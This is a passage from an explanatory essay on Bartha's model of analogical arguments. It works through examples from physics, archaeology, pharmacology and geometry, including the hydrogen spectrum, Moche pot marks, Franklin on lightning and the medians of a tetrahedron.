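Pr(Q* | P*) = Pr(Q*) / Pr(P*)

Learning P* therefore multiplies the probability of Q*, and of every other hypothesis that entails P*, by 1/Pr(P*), so their relative probabilities stay the same. If an inverse-square law deserves more attention than screening by the metal, the reason must come from elsewhere, possibly from the resemblance to gravity.

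The requirement also rules out arguments in which nothing links Q* to P*, which would make the known similarity irrelevant to the hypothesis. For example, the seller's car might start slowly, like the neighbour's, but this is no reason to suspect that it also has a faulty radio like the neighbour's, since a faulty radio would not explain the slow starting.

Easwaran's objection has more force against the strictness of the requirement. Bartha's general condition on the target is only that there be no compelling reason to deny that the connection could hold there. In the explanatory case, the arguer has to know that a connection would hold, which is a much stronger demand and does not follow from the general condition. A scientist with a promising hypothesis may not yet be able to calculate whether it entails the evidence. If the same hypothesis has explained similar evidence elsewhere, this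 might be a good reason to attempt the calculation. It would be more consistent to require only that Q* might entail P*, for all the arguer knows, and to treat a completed derivation as strengthening the argument.

Entailment alone is also too weak a requirement. Suppose Priestley had known only that the electric force is zero at the centre of the sphere. An inverse-square law entails this, for gravity and for electricity, so he could have offered the same argument. But an inverse-cube law also entails it, as does any other law in which the force depends only on distance, because every patch of the sphere has an equally distant patch opposite it, so their forces cancel. Requiring an advocate to state the connection in the source is a better safeguard here than requiring entailment. An advocate who wrote out the derivation would find that it relies on symmetry and never uses the exponent.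 The inverse-square law would then play no essential part in explaining the force at the centre, and the argument would fail at its first step.

The 2020 version of Bartha's pattern replaces "entail" with "explain", which suits the causal form better. An old battery does not entail that a car will be slow to start, since the morning might be warm. For causal explanations, it seems enough that the hypothesis would make the evidence unsurprising.

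### The acoustical analogy for hydrogen

The history of the hydrogen spectrum includes an explanatory analogy that looked good at first and then failed. Glowing hydrogen gas gives off light of only a few colours, which a prism spreads into separate bright lines. Each colour corresponds to a frequency. In the nineteenth century nobody knew why hydrogen produced these frequencies and no others.

Musical instruments were a familiar case of something that produces only certain frequencies. A string of length L, fixed at both ends, can vibrate only in patterns that fit a whole number of half-waves between the ends. If waves travel along the string at speed v, its possible frequencies are

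f = kv/2L, where k = 1, 2, 3, ...

The lowest frequency is the fundamental, and the others, called overtones, are whole-number multiples of it. According to Bartha, the physicists George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney suggested that something similar happens in atoms, and expected the frequencies of spectral lines to be in whole-number ratios.

The argument fits the causal form of Bartha's explanatory pattern. A string sounds only certain notes because it vibrates in a limited set of patterns. If atoms vibrated in the same way, that would explain why hydrogen emits only certain colours. Physicists already regarded both sound and light as waves, so it was reasonable to look for a vibrating source in both cases. They had no independent evidence that atoms behaved like strings, but the argument was meant to show that the idea deserved a test.

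In 1871 Stoney found seemingly striking support for it. Three of hydrogen's four most prominent visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20:27:32, as if they were the 20th, 27th and 32nd multiples of a single fundamental frequency. The wavelengths below are modern values, and the last column gives each frequency on a scale where the red line is 20.

| Line | Wavelength in nanometres | Frequency relative to red = 20 |
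|---|---|---|
| Red | 656.3 | 20 |
| Blue-green | 486.1 | 27.00 |
| Blue-violet | 434.0 | 30.24 |
| Violet | 410.2 | 32.00 |

Three of the lines fit almost perfectly, but the blue-violet line falls at about 30.24 times the fundamental, where a string could have no overtone. Hydrogen also has no lines at 21 to 26 or 28 to 31 times the fundamental, although a string that can vibrate at 20, 27 and 32 times its fundamental can also vibrate at these ten multiples.

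The advocate has a partial answer about the missing lines. A string doesn't always sound all its overtones. If a player plucks it in the middle, the even-numbered multiples are silent. Perhaps something in the hydrogen atom also suppresses most of its overtones. But the advocate would have to say what this is, and why it doesn't suppress the 20th, 27th and 32nd. Suppression can't explain the blue-violet line, because that line's frequency lies between two overtones.

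The advocate could instead choose a smaller fundamental. If we multiply the whole scale by 25, the four lines fall at 500, 675, 756 and 800, all whole numbers. But this makes the problem of missing overtones far worse, since there are now 297 empty places between the red line and the violet one. Any set of measured frequencies will fit some whole-number ratio to within the accuracy of the measurements, so the prediction of whole-number ratios rules out almost nothing unless the numbers have to be small. Bartha says that the argument remained viable until there was convincing evidence that the frequencies could not be put in whole-number ratios. No measurement could provide such evidence if his condition is taken literally. The more useful test is whether small whole numbers fit and most of the expected overtones appear.

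The argument also depends on which musical object serves as the source. Physicists compared atoms to tuning forks as well as strings, but a tuning fork's overtones are not whole-number multiples of its fundamental. The first is a little over six times as high. An advocate who compares hydrogen to a string makes a definite prediction, and the blue-violet line counts against it. One who says only that atoms are like vibrating objects in general avoids this problem but has no reason to expect any particular ratio, because different objects have different patterns of overtones. The phrase "acoustical analogy" could refer to either version, but an advocate who has to state the connection in the source must choose between them.

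Stoney's ratio turned out to have a different explanation. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula that fits all four lines. In modern form, it makes the frequencies proportional to

1/4 − 1/n², where n = 3, 4, 5, 6

This gives 5/36, 3/16, 21/100 and 2/9. Multiplying each by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32, exactly the numbers in the table. Stoney's three lines fit closely because 36, 16 and 9 all divide evenly into 144, while 100 does not. The spectrum does depend on whole numbers, but through their squares, and the frequencies are differences between terms rather than multiples of a fundamental.

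Quantum mechanics later explained the differences. A hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and when it drops from a higher one to a lower one, it emits light whose frequency is proportional to the energy difference. Nothing in the atom has to vibrate like a string at the frequency of the emitted light.

On Bartha's model, the failure of the acoustical analogy does not mean that physicists were wrong to consider it. Before they compared the frequencies carefully, they knew of a shared effect and of a hypothesis that explained it in the source, and they had no strong reason to think that atoms could not vibrate in the same way. The measurements later gave them one. Beyond this single argument, the analogy led physicists for years to look for groups of lines with the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it also limited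 what they looked for. A physicist searching for multiples of one fundamental would have had little reason to try subtracting one inverse square from another.

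## Functional and correlative associations

In Bartha's functional associations, the dependence goes in both directions, while in his correlative associations, no dependence is known. The physicists who compared hydrogen to a string, by contrast, reasoned in one direction, from an effect to a possible cause.

### The marks on Moche pots

The Moche lived in Peru more than a thousand years ago, and archaeologists have found odd markings on the necks of their clay pots. Christopher Donnan interpreted these with the help of present-day Peruvian potters, who put marks called *sígnales* on their pots. The marks let potters who share a kiln or storeroom reclaim their own work. Donnan inferred that the Moche marks also showed ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this as an example of ethnographic analogy, in which archaeologists interpret the remains of an ancient people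 by comparing them with the artefacts of a living one.

Present-day potters make the marks because the marks distinguish their pots, so the marks depend on their use. The use also depends on the marks, since identical marks would not distinguish the pots. Easwaran notes that biological adaptations work the same way. A bird has wings because wings enable birds to fly, and it can fly because it has wings. Neither case is circular, because the bird inherited its wings from ancestors whose wings helped them survive, and a potter marks today's pots because the marks on earlier pots proved useful.

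The advocate of a functional argument has to show that the marks are there because of the proposed use, not just that they can serve it. Marks on old pots may help archaeologists sort fragments, but no potter made them for that purpose. For the source, the reason for the marks is easy to establish, because an archaeologist can ask the potters.

The similar marks, the shared kilns and the cultural continuity between the Moche and today's potters seem to be the critical features. The marks are certainly critical, but their shapes are not, since a cross and a row of dots can both identify an owner. For marks to identify owners, different potters must use different marks, and each potter must keep to the same mark and put it on the pot before firing. Archaeologists can look for this pattern among the ancient pots. If the marks identified potters, pots with the same mark should tend to resemble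 one another in clay and workmanship. If every pot had its own mark, that would count against the ownership hypothesis.

Shared kilns matter because pots by different makers get mixed up in them, as can also happen in a storeroom. This mixing is the critical factor, since a potter who works alone has no need to tell one person's pots from another's. An archaeologist who doesn't know how the Moche fired their pots can still make the argument, because the factor then belongs to the neutral analogy. Evidence that each Moche household fired and stored its pots separately would defeat the argument.

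Cultural continuity is harder to classify because it is a relation between the source and the target, whereas a critical factor belongs to the source alone. The marks that today's potters use don't depend on continuity with the Moche, and would work just as well if the potters' grandparents had invented them. Continuity makes it more likely that the Moche had the same custom. The argument would be weaker without it but would not fail, since any potters who share a kiln need to tell their pots apart.

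Continuity probably matters more when the use of an object depends on convention. The San people of southern Africa have used certain motifs to symbolize religious concepts and hallucinatory experiences, and archaeologists have interpreted similar motifs in ancient rock art the same way. Bartha recounts that archaeologists have applied this analogy to the art of the San's direct ancestors, who lived 3,000 years ago, and to European cave art that is at least 20,000 years old. Advocates of the European analogy cannot rely on customs handed down among the San, so they need another reason to expect the same symbolism, such as a regularity that connects cultures with their environments.

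A critic of the ownership hypothesis can also propose a different use for the marks. The Moche marked many of the mud bricks in the Huaca del Sol, a huge pyramid, and archaeologists commonly think these marks identified the groups who supplied the bricks, presumably without expecting them back. Marks on pots might likewise have recorded who delivered them, in which case they identified the maker but not the owner.

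Deciding between these uses is difficult because nobody can watch a Moche potter at work. Bartha cites archaeology as a field that lacks direct means of testing its hypotheses. Some archaeologists have concluded that they should avoid analogy altogether. Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction Against Analogy*, replies that archaeology cannot do without it, and that it is legitimate if archaeologists observe methodological constraints. Comparing the marks with the clay and workmanship would indirectly test whether the marks identified potters, but not whether potters used them to reclaim their pots.

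### Whether functional arguments are a separate kind

The Moche argument also fits Bartha's explanatory pattern, since ownership explains the marks on present-day pots and would explain those on the ancient ones. This suggests that functional arguments may not be a separate kind. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, Bartha names logical, explanatory and statistical connections but no functional ones, although the fields he covers include biology and archaeology.

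The use is a good explanation of the marks only if the marks are suitable for that use. Requiring suitability is therefore not an extra check that one could cite in defense of the functional kind. If firing had made the Moche marks invisible, the need to identify pots after firing would not explain why potters went on making them.

Archaeologists can also argue from use to form. Suppose they found a kiln that several Moche potters had shared, but found none of the pots. They might infer that the potters had marked their work, as present-day potters do in the same situation. This argument is predictive, because the known similarity, the shared kiln, is what leads potters to make marks. It is weaker than Donnan's, since potters can keep their work apart in other ways, such as stacking it in separate corners of the kiln.

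A functional argument seems to become explanatory or predictive once the advocate says which feature is known and which is projected. Functional arguments therefore probably don't need their own rules for finding critical factors, but the label is still a useful reminder to ask both whether the form suits the use and whether the use explains the form.

### Franklin's twelve particulars

The correlative kind is harder to reduce to the others, because the advocate has no account of how the features depend on one another. Franklin knew that the electrical fluid of the laboratory shared twelve features with lightning, including conduction by metals, a crack or noise, subsisting in water or ice, and a sulphurous smell. He also knew that points attracted this fluid. He admitted that nobody knew whether they would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to find out.

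It isn't obvious which of the twelve shared properties are critical. Franklin could not pick out the ones that caused the attraction to points, because he knew of no cause for it. If all twelve were critical, the argument would fail as soon as someone found that lightning has no smell. If none were, the argument would have no shared property to depend on.

One way to sort the list is to look for things that have some of the features but are not attracted to points. Exploding gunpowder is a good example, especially since Isaac Newton had suggested that lightning came from sulphurous vapours catching fire. Gunpowder gives light, acts swiftly, makes a noise, rends bodies, kills animals, sets fire to things and smells of sulphur. These are seven of Franklin's twelve particulars, yet a pointed rod does not attract an explosion, so they are a poor guide to whether points will attract something.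 Gunpowder does not follow a crooked path, travel along metals or burn when soaked in water, so the three corresponding particulars are better candidates for being critical.

The number of similarities matters more in correlative arguments than in the other kinds. When pharmacologists know how a drug works, one shared mechanism may be enough to make a prediction plausible. In Franklin's case, each similarity is only a sign that lightning shares whatever causes electrical fluid to be attracted to points, so several similarities support his conclusion better than one.

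Let N be the hypothesis that lightning shares whatever is responsible. Suppose that lightning would certainly have each of k features if N were true, and would have them independently, with probabilities q₁, q₂, ..., qₖ, if N were false. Then learning that lightning has all k features changes the odds of N as follows:

new odds = old odds × 1/(q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₖ)

Seven features with q = 0.9 only roughly double the odds, because many things other than electricity have them, whereas three features with q = 0.5 multiply the odds by eight. Extra similarities can therefore help in a correlative argument, as the counting rule implies, but three distinctive ones can easily raise the odds more than seven common ones.

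Variety matters because the calculation assumes the features are independent. Anything powerful enough to melt metal will probably also kill animals and set fire to wood, so these three features provide little more support than one would. Conduction by metals and a crooked path have no such obvious link, so together they provide more support.

The correlation in the source also needs to be observed under varied conditions, for the reason Keynes gave about new instances. Franklin would have learned more from a dozen sparks with different metals, distances and apparatus than from a thousand sparks between the same glass tube and needle.

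Some writers think that arguments like Franklin's need a causal connection. The logician George Joyce, whom Norton quotes in *The Material Theory of Induction*, held that an analogical argument is fallacious unless the shared feature and the projected one are causally related. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, argues that we must understand in causal terms what it means for a difference between source and target to be irrelevant. They may be right about why such arguments succeed. If lightning had resembled electric sparks by coincidence, the resemblance would have been no guide to how lightning behaves near a pointed rod. But Joyce's condition could not have helped Franklin decide whether to call for an experiment, because in 1749 he could not know whether his argument met it. Bartha's model is meant for such decisions, so it has to work with what the arguer knows.

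### Morphine, meperidine and the tails of mice

Schaumann's inference about meperidine also relied on a correlation. Morphine relieves pain and makes a mouse's tail curl, but neither effect causes the other. The curled tail in mice given meperidine was at most a sign that the drug acted on the body as morphine does.

Schaumann relied mainly on one similarity, whereas Franklin had twelve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the compounds Schaumann was testing also had a chemical structure similar to morphine's, but the tail effect distinguished meperidine. A single similarity can be enough if it is rare. If only one in a hundred drugs that act differently from morphine would make a mouse's tail curl, q in the calculation above would be 0.01, and this one observation would multiply the odds by a hundred.

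Pharmacologists had previously seen this tail curling only with morphine. That is strong evidence that the effect is rare if they had tried hundreds of other drugs on mice, but weak evidence if they had tried only three. An advocate should therefore report the drugs that didn't curl tails as well as the one that did.

The correlation also gave Schaumann no more reason to expect pain relief than morphine's other effects. Morphine slows breathing and is addictive, and the tail effect was just as good a reason to expect these effects from meperidine, which has both. If meperidine had shared only some of morphine's effects, the correlation alone could not have shown which ones.

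Correlative arguments are easy to defeat. If a stimulant had also curled the tails of mice but relieved no pain, an advocate who knew the mechanism might have explained the exception, perhaps by showing that the stimulant curled tails by a different route. Schaumann had no mechanism to appeal to, so a few such exceptions would have left him with no reason to expect pain relief from meperidine.

Differences between the source and the target are also hard to dismiss. An electric spark in Franklin's laboratory was at most a few inches long, while a lightning bolt can be several miles long. Nobody could show that length was irrelevant, because nobody knew what the attraction to points depended on. Franklin's advocate could only lengthen the sparks and check that points still attracted them, but even the longest spark would be far shorter than the shortest bolt. On Bartha's model, this doubt doesn't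 defeat the argument, since nobody knew that length was critical either, but it gives the advocate a reason to seek an experiment with real lightning instead of listing more similarities.

In both cases, researchers later found the missing connection. French experimenters drew sparks from a pointed iron rod during a storm in 1752, and scientists came to recognize that lightning and the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, share what Bartha calls a "common nature". In the 1970s, pharmacologists identified the opioid receptors through which morphine and meperidine produce both pain relief and the curled tail. Someone testing a new drug can now check whether it activates these receptors, rather than relying on the tail alone.

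### Arguments that fit two kinds

Franklin's argument can also be read as explanatory. Perhaps lightning, like sparks, has the twelve particulars because it is electrical. When an argument fits two kinds, the advocate should state the connection each way, test both versions, and say which one the conclusion depends on.

| Version | Connection in the source | What would count against it | Conclusion |
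|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative | the particulars and attraction to points regularly occur together | sparks that have the particulars but are not attracted to points | points may attract lightning |
| Explanatory | the electrical fluid produces the particulars | an effect of the electrical fluid that lightning is known to lack | lightning may be electrical |

The correlative version is enough for deciding whether a pointed rod is worth testing, but a claim about what lightning is requires the explanatory version. The explanatory version can also lead to the prediction that points attract lightning, through the additional claim that lightning is electrical. That claim gives a reason for the prediction, but it may be false.

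The Moche argument shows that the second version may not be available. If ownership does not explain the marks, the advocate might argue instead from a correlation between marked pots and the need to identify owners. But potters from one region cannot establish that correlation, because they may have learned the custom from one another. The advocate would need to survey many unrelated groups of potters, including some who mark their pots for other reasons and some who share kilns without marking anything.

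Even when both versions pass, they are not two independent arguments, because they rely on the same facts about the source and the target. The advocate also has to keep the two conclusions separate. If a critic doubts that lightning is electrical, replying that a pointed rod is worth testing anyway does not address the doubt.

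## Potential for generalization: testing whether the connection could hold in the target

Once an advocate has stated a connection in the source, the critic can ask whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Bartha requires that it could, a condition he calls potential for generalization. To meet it, the advocate has to show only that a generalization covering both domains might be true, for all anyone knows.

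### The two tests

In his 2020 paper, Bartha turns the condition into two tests. Let X₁, ..., Xₙ be the critical factors, which play an essential part in the prior association, and let X₁*, ..., Xₙ* be their counterparts in the target.

- Overlap: we know that at least one of X₁*, ..., Xₙ* holds in the target.
- No critical disanalogy: we do not know of any of X₁*, ..., Xₙ* that it fails in the target.

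If an argument passes both tests, its conclusion Q* is prima facie plausible, which means that it is a serious possibility and deserves investigation. (In stating this schema, the paper misprints the second test as "No critical analogy". An argument with no critical analogy would fail the overlap test.)

For the car seller, the critical factors were make, age, mileage and a sound engine. The seller knows that the two cars match in make, age and mileage, so there is overlap. Nobody has inspected the seller's engine, so the seller knows of no critical factor that is missing, and the argument passes. Overlap requires only one critical factor that we know to hold, but the argument fails if we know that any critical factor is missing, however many others hold.

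As Bartha writes the schema, passing both tests is sufficient for a plausible conclusion. Easwaran's review of Bartha uses "iff", and on his version an argument that fails either test does not make its conclusion plausible at all. This is closer to how Bartha applies the tests, since he rejects arguments over a single critical disanalogy.

Before anyone can apply the tests, the advocate has to decide which factors are critical and which features of the target correspond to them. Bartha leaves both decisions to context and expects the critic to challenge them.

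### Known to be absent, or not known to be present

The result of the tests depends on what people know about the target as well as on what the target is like. The engine of the seller's car could be in any of three positions:

| What the seller knows | Status of the critical factor | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic found the engine sound | known to hold | passes, and is stronger than before |
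| Nobody has inspected the engine | unknown | passes, with a reason to inspect the engine |
| A mechanic found the engine worn out | known to fail | defeated |

A critic who says "you haven't checked the engine" has therefore pointed out what to investigate next, but hasn't refuted the argument. If the engine is worn out and nobody has looked, the argument is still good in Bartha's sense, even though its conclusion is false. On Bartha's model, ignorance of a critical factor leaves an argument weaker than it could be but doesn't defeat it, whereas Mill seems to have held ignorance against Reid's argument about the planets.

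This leniency might seem to reward an advocate for not investigating. A seller who suspects a serious fault could avoid the mechanic and still say that no critical factor is known to fail. Talking with a critic offers some protection, because the critic may know things the advocate doesn't, which count once mentioned, but the argument still passes if neither of them has investigated.

The tests also don't account for evidence that falls short of knowledge. Suppose blue smoke comes out of the exhaust whenever the seller starts the car. The seller has good reason to think the engine is worn out, but doesn't yet know it. Read literally, the second test treats this engine the same as one that nobody has ever heard running.

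### Two wordings of the condition

Bartha's general statements of the condition handle the smoking car better than his tests do, but they differ from each other. The 2020 paper requires "no compelling reason" to deny that the connection could extend to the target, a wording close to Hesse's causal condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry requires "reason to think" that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

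The two wordings differ in who has to supply a reason. Suppose the seller has inherited a car in a locked garage and knows nothing about it. The seller has no compelling reason to deny that it would sell for £6,000, as the neighbour's did, so the case satisfies the 2020 wording. It does not satisfy the encyclopedia wording, because the seller also has no reason to think the car would sell for that much.

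The overlap test removes most of this difference. The seller has to know at least one critical factor of the inherited car before the argument can pass, so the two tests together are stricter than the 2020 wording alone. They are still not very strict, because the argument passes if the seller learns only that the car is five years old, although it could be any make and have any mileage. Easwaran writes that this weakness worried him for much of Bartha's book, until he reached its argument for why passing the tests should count.

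The best reading seems to combine the two wordings. The advocate must know of at least one critical factor that holds, and a critic can defeat the argument with compelling evidence that another fails, even without proof. Heavy blue smoke would then defeat the seller's argument, but a general worry that old engines wear out would not.

### Rectangles and boxes

Bartha's main mathematical example shows how the tests work when the connection is a proof. It uses a calculus proof that, among rectangles whose sides x and y have a fixed sum c, the area x(c − x) is greatest when both sides equal c/2.

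The conjecture is that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with edges x, y and z, but Bartha's texts differ on which boxes to compare. In the 2020 paper, and in his chapter for Aberdein and Dove's *The Argument of Mathematics* (2013), he fixes the total length of the edges, 4(x + y + z), which he calls the perimeter of the box. In the encyclopedia entry he fixes the surface area, 2(xy + yz + zx). The first constraint applies when bending a length of wire into the frame of a box, and the second when cutting a box from a sheet of cardboard.

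| What the proof uses | Rectangles | Boxes with fixed total edge length | Boxes with fixed surface area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed quantity | x + y = c | x + y + z = c | xy + yz + zx = s |
| A formula for what we maximize | xy | xyz | xyz |
| A way to eliminate one edge | y = c − x | z = c − x − y | z = (s − xy)/(x + y) |
| A test for a maximum | the slope is zero, positive before and negative after | the slopes in x and in y are both zero | the slopes in x and in y are both zero |

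Every item in the proof has a counterpart for both kinds of box, so both arguments pass. The advocate can see this without proving anything about boxes.

The match in the last row is looser than the others. For rectangles, the change of sign shows that the point is a maximum, but for boxes, two zero slopes only identify a candidate. The advocate needs another reason to think the volume is greatest there. The volume shrinks towards zero as a box becomes very flat or very thin, so the greatest volume must lie somewhere in between.

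Completing the proofs goes beyond what the tests require, but it shows how much the choice of fixed quantity matters. With fixed total edge length, the volume is xy(c − x − y). Its slopes are y(c − 2x − y) and x(c − x − 2y), which are both zero only when x = y = c/3. Then z = c/3 too, and the box is a cube. With fixed surface area, the volume is xy(s − xy)/(x + y), and its slopes are

y²(s − x² − 2xy)/(x + y)² and x²(s − y² − 2xy)/(x + y)²

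If both are zero, then x² + 2xy = y² + 2xy, so x = y. Then s = 3x² and z = x, so the box is again a cube.

Both conjectures are true, but the edge-length version follows the original proof more closely. Its fixed quantity is still a sum of edge lengths, so one of them can be eliminated with a single subtraction, whereas the fixed quantity in the surface-area version is a sum of products.

A rectangle's perimeter is both the total length of its edges and the size of its boundary, but in three dimensions these are different quantities. A cube with 10 cm edges needs 120 cm of wire for its frame and 600 cm² of cardboard for its faces. A box measuring 5 by 10 by 15 cm needs the same length of wire but only 550 cm² of cardboard. So the wire-frame argument has a critical disanalogy if the advocate names "the size of the boundary is fixed" as a critical factor, and the cardboard argument has one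 if the advocate names "the sum of the edges is fixed". The proof requires only a fixed quantity that determines the last edge once we know the others, and if the advocate names that as the critical factor instead, both arguments pass.

The advocate of the cardboard version can also improve the match by comparing the sides of the rectangle with the areas of three faces that meet at a corner, xy, yz and zx, instead of with the edges of the box. These areas have a fixed sum, and their product is (xyz)², the square of the volume. The wire-frame result tells us that three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal. The volume is therefore greatest when the three faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube.

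### Counterparts that nobody should accept

Choosing counterparts freely can also produce nonsense. In his 2013 chapter, Bartha shows that one can rewrite the formula for area so that it "resembles" an absurd formula for boxes. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, give a simpler example. With a small correction (their version yields the area minus 1), it writes the area of a rectangle as

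xⁿ⁻¹yⁿ⁻¹ − sinⁿ⁻²(xy) + 1, where n = 2

This equals xy, because the sine is raised to the power 0 and becomes 1. If we set n = 3 and add a third edge, we get x²y²z² − sin(xyz) + 1. By analogy, the cube should maximize this quantity too.

Bartha answers such tricks by requiring that correspondences be admissible. The source proof must provide some justification for an unusual way of writing a formula. He rejects his own absurd formula because it treats x and y differently, whereas the proof treats them alike. Cangiotti and Nappo reply that their formula treats x and y alike and is just as absurd. They would instead require, as Hesse did, that people be able to recognize the significance of a similarity before they hear the argument.

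Their example does show that symmetry is not enough. A critic can still reject the formula on mathematical grounds, because the box that maximizes it depends on the unit of length. Among boxes made with 120 cm of wire, the cube maximizes the new quantity if we measure in centimetres, which gives it a volume of 1,000. If we measure in metres, its volume is 0.001, and a nearly flat box does better. No fact about the shapes of boxes can depend on the choice of unit. But this objection is to the choice of counterparts, and an advocate who was allowed to keep the formula would pass both tests.

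### The altitudes of a tetrahedron

One analogy between triangles and tetrahedra clearly fails the tests. It concerns altitudes, and its application here is a reconstruction, not an example from Bartha. An altitude of a triangle is the line through a corner at right angles to the opposite side, and the three altitudes of any triangle meet in a point. An altitude of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, is the line through a corner at right angles to the opposite face. By analogy, one might conjecture that the four altitudes of a tetrahedron also meet in a point.

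One proof for triangles redraws the altitudes as lines of a larger triangle:

1. Through each corner of the triangle ABC, draw a line parallel to the opposite side. These lines form a larger triangle, and A, B and C are the midpoints of its sides.
2. The altitude through A is at right angles to BC, so it is also at right angles to the larger triangle's side through A. It is the perpendicular bisector of that side.
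3. The midpoint of a side is equally far from both ends, and so is every other point on the perpendicular bisector.
4. Two of the perpendicular bisectors cross at a point that is equally far from all three corners of the larger triangle. The third bisector must therefore pass through it as well.

Much of this carries over to the tetrahedron, so there is plainly overlap. We can draw a plane through each corner, parallel to the opposite face. The four planes form a larger tetrahedron, and each original corner is the centroid of one of its faces (the average position of that face's three corners). The altitude through A is perpendicular to the face of the larger tetrahedron that contains A.

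The third step fails. The points on an altitude can be equally far from the three corners of the larger face only if the centroid of that face is too, which requires the face to be an equilateral triangle. In a right-angled triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), for example, the centroid (1, 1) is √2 from the right-angled corner and √5 from each of the others. The fourth step is also a problem, because two lines in a plane cross unless they are parallel, while two lines in space can miss each other without being parallel. Anyone who knows these facts knows of a critical disanalogy, so this proof gives no reason to take the conjecture seriously.

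The conjecture is false. Start at a corner of a cube, A, and walk along three edges in three different directions, to B, then C, then D. These four corners form a tetrahedron. The edge AB is at right angles to the face BCD, so it lies along the altitude through A. For the same reason, the edge CD lies along the altitude through D, and these two altitudes never meet.

However, a critical disanalogy does not by itself show that a conclusion is false. If we remove a corner of a wooden block with one straight cut, the piece is a tetrahedron whose three edges at that corner are at right angles to one another. Its four altitudes meet at that corner, even though its faces need not be equilateral. So the altitudes of some tetrahedra do meet, but for a reason unrelated to the proof about midpoints.

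### The medians, and the choice of proof

Bartha's own example concerns medians. A median of a triangle joins a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, and a median of a tetrahedron joins a corner to the centroid of the opposite face. The three medians of a triangle meet at a single point, so perhaps the four medians of a tetrahedron do too.

Bartha considers a proof with coordinates. If A, B and C are the positions of a triangle's corners, the midpoint of AB is X = (A + B)/2, and the points on the median from C are (1 − t)C + tX, with t between 0 and 1. Setting t = 2/3 gives (A + B + C)/3. This expression is symmetric in A, B and C, so the same point lies on the other two medians. For a tetrahedron with a fourth corner D, the centroid of face ABC is (A + B + C)/3, and we can write the points on the median from D in the same way, so the analogical argument passes the tests. The proof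 is just as easy to complete, since t = 3/4 gives (A + B + C + D)/4, which lies on all four medians.

Another proof relies on Ceva's theorem. Let X, Y and Z be points on the sides AB, BC and CA of a triangle. The theorem implies that the lines joining them to the opposite corners meet in a point if

(AX/XB) × (BY/YC) × (CZ/ZA) = 1

For the medians, each ratio is 1. According to Cangiotti and Nappo, Bartha considers an argument based on this proof not plausible because Ceva's theorem has no clear counterpart in three dimensions.

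Cangiotti and Nappo take the opposite view. They find the analogy most convincing in pure geometry, where a median always joins a corner to the centre of mass of whatever lies opposite. They think coordinates weaken it, because only a resemblance between the formulas (A + B)/2 and (A + B + C)/3 remains.

Their remark about centres of mass can be turned into a proof. If equal weights are placed at the corners of a triangle ABC, the weights at A and B balance at the midpoint of AB, so the balance point of all three lies on the median from C. By the same reasoning it lies on the other two medians, so all three medians meet there. Each step has an obvious counterpart for four equal weights at the corners of a tetrahedron. The argument therefore passes Bartha's tests without coordinates, and his model can explain why their geometrical intuition counts as evidence.

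It would be odd to dismiss a conjecture because one proof does not carry over, and Bartha's model does not require this. He treats each proof as the basis of a separate argument, so the argument from Ceva's theorem can fail while the arguments from coordinates and from weights succeed. One good argument is enough to make the conjecture plausible. When an advocate finds a disanalogy, Bartha advises abandoning the analogy or looking for a proof that avoids the problematic step.

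### Factors with no counterpart

Ceva's theorem also suggests that the result of the second test may depend on what the advocate knows. In his 2013 chapter, Bartha counts an argument as failing if something in the source proof has a false counterpart in the target or no meaningful counterpart. But a missing counterpart may be found later. Mathematicians have stated versions of Ceva's theorem for tetrahedra, so an advocate who knows one of them could start from the same proof and get a different result.

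This stricter rule causes trouble for one of the most admired analogies in mathematics, as Bartha recognizes. In the 1730s, Leonhard Euler wanted the exact sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... He began with polynomials. If a polynomial has highest power n, constant term a₀ and non-zero roots α₁, ..., αₙ, then it equals

a₀(1 − x/α₁)(1 − x/α₂)...(1 − x/αₙ)

Euler then treated an infinite series in the same way. The function (sin x)/x equals 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − ..., and its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. By analogy,

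1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − ... = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)...

The coefficient of x² is −1/6 on the left and −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π² on the right. Equating the two gives π²/6 for the sum, which is correct.

The proof for polynomials uses the highest power, and an infinite series has none. On the strict rule, Euler's argument therefore fails the second test, although Bartha considers it plausible. He responds by refining his account of which similarities are admissible. It would be simpler to treat a missing counterpart as a gap the advocate has to fill, rather than as a factor known to fail. Euler's advocate can say that stopping the series at any point gives a polynomial, which has a highest power, and that the series is the limit of these polynomials. This doesn't prove the result, but it gives the critic a specific claim to examine.

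### Results that change with knowledge

An argument can pass both tests and still have a false conclusion. Bartha's example comes from group theory, where the order in which elements are multiplied may matter. If (ab)² = a²b² for all elements a and b of a group, then abab = aabb. Cancelling an a on the left and a b on the right gives ba = ab, so the order doesn't matter. By analogy, one might expect the same conclusion if (ab)³ = a³b³ for all a and b.

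According to Bartha, the proof uses the definition of powers, regrouping of products, and cancellation. All of these are available in the new case, so the argument passes the test. But the conclusion is false. In one group with 27 elements, the cube of every element is the identity, the element that plays the role of 1. Both sides of (ab)³ = a³b³ therefore always equal the identity, but the order of multiplication still matters.

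A critic could have grown suspicious after one line of algebra. Cancelling an a and a b from ababab = aaabbb leaves baba = aabb, which is not the same as ba = ab. If the advocate had listed "after cancelling, only ba = ab remains" among the critical factors, the critic would have known of a disanalogy. The result of the tests therefore depends on how finely the advocate divides the proof and how far anyone has tried to carry it over. Bartha intends the tests for use before anyone attempts the proof, when a conjecture like this one deserves a few minutes' work.

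In the empirical sciences, new knowledge usually comes from observation. The repaired version of Reid's argument, applied to plants on Mars, would have passed both tests in 1785, because sunlight was an overlap between Earth and Mars and nobody had reliable knowledge about water on Mars. It failed once astronomers established that the Martian surface has no lasting bodies of water.

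## Plausibility in place of probability

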